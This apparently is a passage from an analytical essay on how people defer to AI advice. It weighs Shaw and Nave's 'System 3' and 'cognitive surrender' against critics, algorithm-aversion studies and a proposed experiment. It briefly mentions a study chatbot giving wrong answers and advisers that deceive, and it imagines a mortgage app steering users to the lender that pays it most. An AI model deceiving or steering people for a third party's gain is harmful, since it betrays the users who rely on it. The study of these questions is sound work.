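The AI is right about 90 scans and the doctor about 80. They disagree on 20 scans, and the AI is right about 15 of those. If the doctor always adopts the AI's verdict, she gets 90 right. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, she can expect to get 85 right, which is the 75 they both get right plus half of the 20 on which they disagree. The argument for preemption is that giving her own opinion equal weight makes her less accurate. But she may know something about a few patients that the AI did not consider, such as an old injury that looks like a tumour. If this lets her identify four of the five cases in which only she is right, she can override the AI in those four and get 94 right.

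Lange would have a user defer to the AI by default, unless the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, the AI shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the AI probably missed. These conditions set a standard for when accepting an answer is reasonable, which the concept of surrender lacks. The participants in Shaw and Nave's third study who received feedback could learn that the chatbot often made mistakes, so by Lange's standard they had reason to stop deferring to it. Participants without feedback had to notice the errors themselves.

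Lange thinks AI makes the usual problems of deference worse. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt, its users may assume that it has already considered everything they know, and it often gives a verdict without reasons. The last point applies less to Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which explained its answers. These are all differences in degree, which supports the objection to adding a system. But Lange writes about when people should defer, and he did not measure when or why they do. His work shows that a suitable concept, deference, already existed, but it does not show that people follow a chatbot for the same reasons they follow a doctor.

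Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues predict that people would accept the chatbot's answers at the same high rates, and with the same inflated confidence, if a confident human adviser gave them. Testing this prediction could establish whether external aids justify adding a system. Shaw and Nave compared people who had AI with people who had no help, so their results can't show whether the prediction is right.

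### Advice from people and from algorithms

Earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues compared the two kinds of adviser directly. Participants forecast how well business students had done, based on their applications, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate a person was, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay.

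Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than people in all five studies. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare it to a driver who stops trusting her GPS after one bad route but would forgive herself for the same error.

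In most of the studies people chose between the model and themselves, and they may have preferred their own forecasts. The fourth study is more relevant to deference because its 354 participants chose between the model and another person. Again, seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it, but their confidence in both advisers fell. Average confidence in the model was 3.30 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.86 among those who had seen the model's. For the human forecaster, the corresponding figures were 3.11 and 2.79. So the contrast between machines and people is weaker when the person is somebody else.

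Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the other direction. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of an earlier group and almost exactly right. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as the weight on advice:

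weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would revise it to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

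People also preferred algorithms when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting who would be attracted to whom. This preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' first experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies also tended to prefer the model if they had seen no results. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. Shaw and Nave's participants behaved somewhat similarly when they received feedback and pay, although they became more selective rather than turning against the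 chatbot altogether.

Later reviews find no fixed preference between AI and humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the subject area and with the label researchers gave the AI. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not require personalization, as with predicting a product's sales.

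Recent studies also separate the effect of a label from the effect of the content it describes. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people read advice with a true label, a false label or none. They rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on eight of ten measures, including the clarity of its reasoning and their willingness to rely on it. Labels had much less effect than the advice itself. Labels had more effect in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where people judged the reasoning in written comments and trusted a comment less if it was labelled as AI-written. Familiarity with AI did not appear to protect people from this bias.

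These results fit the idea that people treat AI as one more adviser, trusting it more or less depending on the subject and its record. A difference in how much weight people give its advice would not justify adding a new system, just as trusting a doctor more than a neighbour about a rash does not make doctors a system of thought. But most of this research measured preferences, ratings or the weight given to advice, while surrender concerns whether people check the advice. Patients could find an AI and a doctor equally persuasive but question only the doctor.

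### An experiment that could decide the matter

To test the prediction about human advisers, researchers could combine Shaw and Nave's optional chatbot with Logg and colleagues' identical advice:

1. Participants answer each problem alone and rate their confidence.
2. They may then consult an adviser, whom the researchers describe to half of them as an AI and to the other half as a human expert. The wording and the delay are the same for both, and the advice is randomly right or wrong.
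3. Before giving a final answer, they can open a page of evidence that would expose a mistake.
4. Afterwards they estimate how reliable the adviser was and identify which answers they had worked out themselves.

The first step shows whose mind the advice changed, and the third shows who checked it. The last step tests Shaw and Nave's suggestion that people may mistake the AI's reasoning for their own.

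| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People switch, check and claim answers as their own equally often with both advisers | Surrender is ordinary deference |
| People switch more and check less with the AI, but only because they expect it to be more accurate | Surrender is ordinary deference to a more trusted adviser |
| People check the AI less even when they consider both advisers equally reliable | Something about AI itself reduces scrutiny |

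Only the last result would support the fourth premise, and even that result would not identify the cause. Since human experts are slower and less patient than a chatbot, a second version should vary the delay and the number of questions people can ask. If people scrutinized an instant, tireless human adviser as little as they do an AI, the cause would be availability, and a search engine or a telephone helpline might have the same effect.

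The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' review, researchers need roughly this many people in each group, by a common rule of thumb:

16 / 0.21² ≈ 363

To conclude that the two advisers have the same effect, researchers would also have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter.

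Jones and colleagues have already run part of such a test. In their fourth experiment, they compared types of persuader and showed participants their adviser's actual identity at the end. They also asked participants whether any incorrect statements were likely to be honest mistakes or deliberate deception. That question is worth including because people may forgive one but not the other. But these advisers tried to change people's minds, whereas Shaw and Nave's theory concerns an adviser that people can ignore.

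### Whether people can surrender to themselves

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues have two more objections to System 3, one of which is that the theory is self-defeating. They write, "We don't surrender epistemically to ourselves." If people surrender to AI, then AI must be separate from them, so it can't be a system of their own minds alongside Systems 1 and 2.

This objection depends on a claim that Shaw and Nave do not make. They place System 3 outside the brain and write that people internalize it only "in consequence", in that its answers affect what they think and do. People may also be able to surrender to a part of themselves. A dieter who gives in to a craving surrenders to her own impulse, much as a person who accepts the intuitive answer of 10 cents lets System 1 decide. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' own idea of cognitive colonization requires that a part of the mind can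 work against the person.

The objection does show that the word "system" is ambiguous. Shaw and Nave describe their theory as a revision of "cognitive architecture", which suggests a new part of the mind. They also call it a "triadic cognitive ecology", which suggests a person and a machine working together. The second description avoids the contradiction, but it makes System 3 a different sort of thing from Systems 1 and 2.

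The other objection is that much AI acts without anyone consulting it, as when a search engine ranks results. Shaw and Nave's theory allows for this in principle, because their diagram shows System 3 processing information before a person starts thinking, and their examples include a dating app that selects matches. But their experiments tested only a chatbot that people could choose to consult, so the objection applies more to their evidence than to their theory. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues add that consultation is becoming a less typical way of using AI, but they give no figures for this, and people still ask chatbots many questions.

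### Applying the same tests to System 0

If AI advice is only a faster and more available form of human advice, AI filtering may also be only a more extensive form of human filtering. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that recent AI, unlike newspapers and television, adapts to each person and learns from her responses. But a good bookseller also learns from a regular customer, remembering what she bought, noticing what she returned and setting aside a novel before she thinks to look for one. An algorithm does this for millions of people rather than a few dozen, which is a difference in degree.

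Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue against System 3 on the grounds that a larger effect is not enough to show a different mechanism, but they do not apply this standard consistently. They take Glickman and Sharot's finding that AI amplified people's bias more than other people did as a sign of "a different mechanism than deference". Ordinary learning from a more biased adviser could explain at least part of that larger effect.

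System 0 has also been presented as the mechanism behind Shaw and Nave's results. This is unlikely, because System 0 requires habitual use and adaptation to the individual. Shaw and Nave's participants could use the chatbot for only seven problems, and its errors did not depend on who was asking. Some participants may already have had a habit of trusting ChatGPT, but nothing in the experiment filtered their information before they read the problem.

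They also argue that surrender ends when a person stops consulting the AI, so Shaw and Nave can't easily explain biases that persist afterward. But Shaw and Nave list a route in which repeated exposure to AI gradually changes a person's intuitions. Both theories can accommodate lasting bias, and so can a theory with no extra system, since people learn from whatever they encounter often.

An experiment on filtering could resemble the one on advice. Researchers would give everyone the same shortlist of restaurants, telling some people that an algorithm had chosen it for them, others that a hotel concierge had, and the rest nothing about its source. If all three groups chose the same restaurants and were equally unlikely to look beyond the list, the shortlist itself, rather than its source, would explain their choices. A longer version could let the algorithm or concierge learn from each choice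 over several weeks, to test whether people come to mistake either one's selections for their own preferences.

Another drawback of System 0 is that the proposal relies on the extended mind thesis. Tyler Brooke-Wilson told Communications of the ACM that this thesis has had little effect on the practice of cognitive science, and that "very few people" now model notebooks as extensions of their owners' minds. The thesis may still be true, but psychologists can study how a filter changes people's choices without first deciding whether the filter is part of those people's minds.

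### What the numbers count

Systems 1 and 2 differ in how a person thinks, while System 3 differs from both mainly in being a machine outside the person. Adding it to the other two is like sorting books into long, short and borrowed, even though a borrowed book is also long or short.

Machines also vary in how they work. Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues, in *System 0/1/2/3*, describe how AI researchers already use Kahneman's terms for language models. When a model simply predicts the next word, researchers often compare it to System 1. When it reasons step by step, checks its own answer or stops to use a calculator, they compare it to System 2. There are thus two separate questions, how something works out an answer and where this happens:

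| | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | She thinks of 10 cents | A language model answers immediately |
| In steps | She solves the equation | A language model works through the equation before answering |

Either type of process can be carried out by a person or by an external aid, which gives four combinations. System 3 covers both of the combinations that involve an external aid. It would be just as reasonable to keep two types of process and say in each case who or what carried them out.

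Shaw and Nave could answer that they are dividing up the causes of a decision, and that AI deserves its own place because it can change independently of the person. If a company updates its chatbot, thousands of users may give different answers the next day although nothing about them has changed. This is a good reason to include AI as a separate component in a model of decisions, but it applies equally to hospital guidelines and textbooks, which can also be revised without any change in the people who use them.

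If every outside source counted as a separate system, a patient who reads a leaflet, asks a nurse and follows the hospital's guidelines would use three extra systems. Shaw and Nave's definition of System 3 excludes the leaflet because it can't respond to the patient, and the nurse because she isn't automated. This keeps the number of systems down, but only by assuming that automation matters. To justify counting a chatbot but not a nurse, Shaw and Nave would have to show that patients think differently when the adviser is automated, and no experiment has yet established that.

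Taniguchi and colleagues number their systems solely by how quickly each one changes. System 0, the fastest, consists of the body's own mechanics. Their example is a walking machine that can descend a slope without computer control because its legs have the right shape and weight. Systems 1 and 2 come next. System 3, the slowest, covers how societies develop shared languages and other symbols over long periods.

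| Source | System 0 | System 3 | What the number reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues | AI that filters information | No such system of their own | Acting before a person thinks |
| Shaw and Nave | No such system | AI that a person can consult | Being added to the existing two |
| *System 0/1/2/3* | The body's mechanics | Collective intelligence | How fast each system changes |

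In the four-system scheme, books and institutions don't need systems of their own because they belong to the collective system, System 3. The scheme's reliance on speed is a weakness because Evans and Stanovich think speed usually accompanies the two types of thinking but doesn't define them. Its System 3 also isn't something one person uses to solve a problem. A paper with "System 3" in its title could be about a chatbot or the history of a language.

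### What the extensions add and what they risk

The new theories have been useful whether or not external aids count as additional systems. Before Shaw and Nave, researchers could say that someone had offloaded a task or followed a faulty machine, but psychology had no common term for handing over a whole question and adopting the answer unchecked. Several papers from 2026 now call this "cognitive surrender". Elizabeth Churchill told Communications of the ACM that System 0 raises new questions about how people and machines can work together. The concept also draws attention to what happened before a person started choosing, which experiments leave out when they begin with a complete problem on the screen.

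Shaw and Nave's routes also lead to testable predictions. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely on AI more, but participants with a deadline did not consult the chatbot more often. Even if AI is only another source of advice, a theory that specifies when people will consult it, follow it and override it is more useful than a general warning about dependence.

The main risk is mistaking a name for an explanation. Shaw and Nave call surrender a "central mechanism" by which AI suppresses deliberation. But they identify it from the fact that people gave the AI's wrong answer, so it can't also explain why they gave that answer. They attach similar importance to their finding that the more often people used the AI, the more closely their accuracy followed its accuracy. Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose that people who solve 46% of problems alone copy a source on half of them,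 chosen at random. Their accuracy would be:

0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 100 = 73% when the source is always right

0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0 = 23% when it is always wrong

The 50-point gap equals the share of problems they copied. The gap would be the same if they had copied from a friend or a faulty answer key, whether or not they had thought carefully first.

The name can also group people who are doing different things. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* interprets the fall in students' time on word problems as cognitive surrender. Some of those students may have believed whatever the chatbot told them. Others may have pasted in an answer to finish their homework without caring whether it was right, so they never adopted it as their own judgment. A teacher would need to give the first group practice in checking answers and the second a reason to do the homework.

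Describing AI as a system of thought can also distract from the people who design it. The company behind a chatbot decides how certain its answers sound and whether to show sources. If a mortgage app recommends whichever lender pays it the most, saying that its customer surrendered emphasizes her mistake and leaves out the company's. Shaw and Nave do recommend that designers add signs of uncertainty, and Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues include outside interests in their definition of colonization. But phrases such as "functional cognitive agent" still make the AI sound like the one responsible.

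Adding a third system can repeat a problem with the first two, the assumption that each system's features occur together. Shaw and Nave describe System 3 as fast, low in effort, emotionally neutral and accurate on structured tasks, though they allow that its speed and effort vary. Nobody has shown that these features occur together across the many kinds of AI. A model that reasons in steps may take several minutes to answer, a companion app may use emotional language, and a chatbot that responds instantly may get a simple sum wrong. Researchers studying how people respond to one of these products would learn more from measuring its speed, tone and accuracy separately than from classifying it as System 3.
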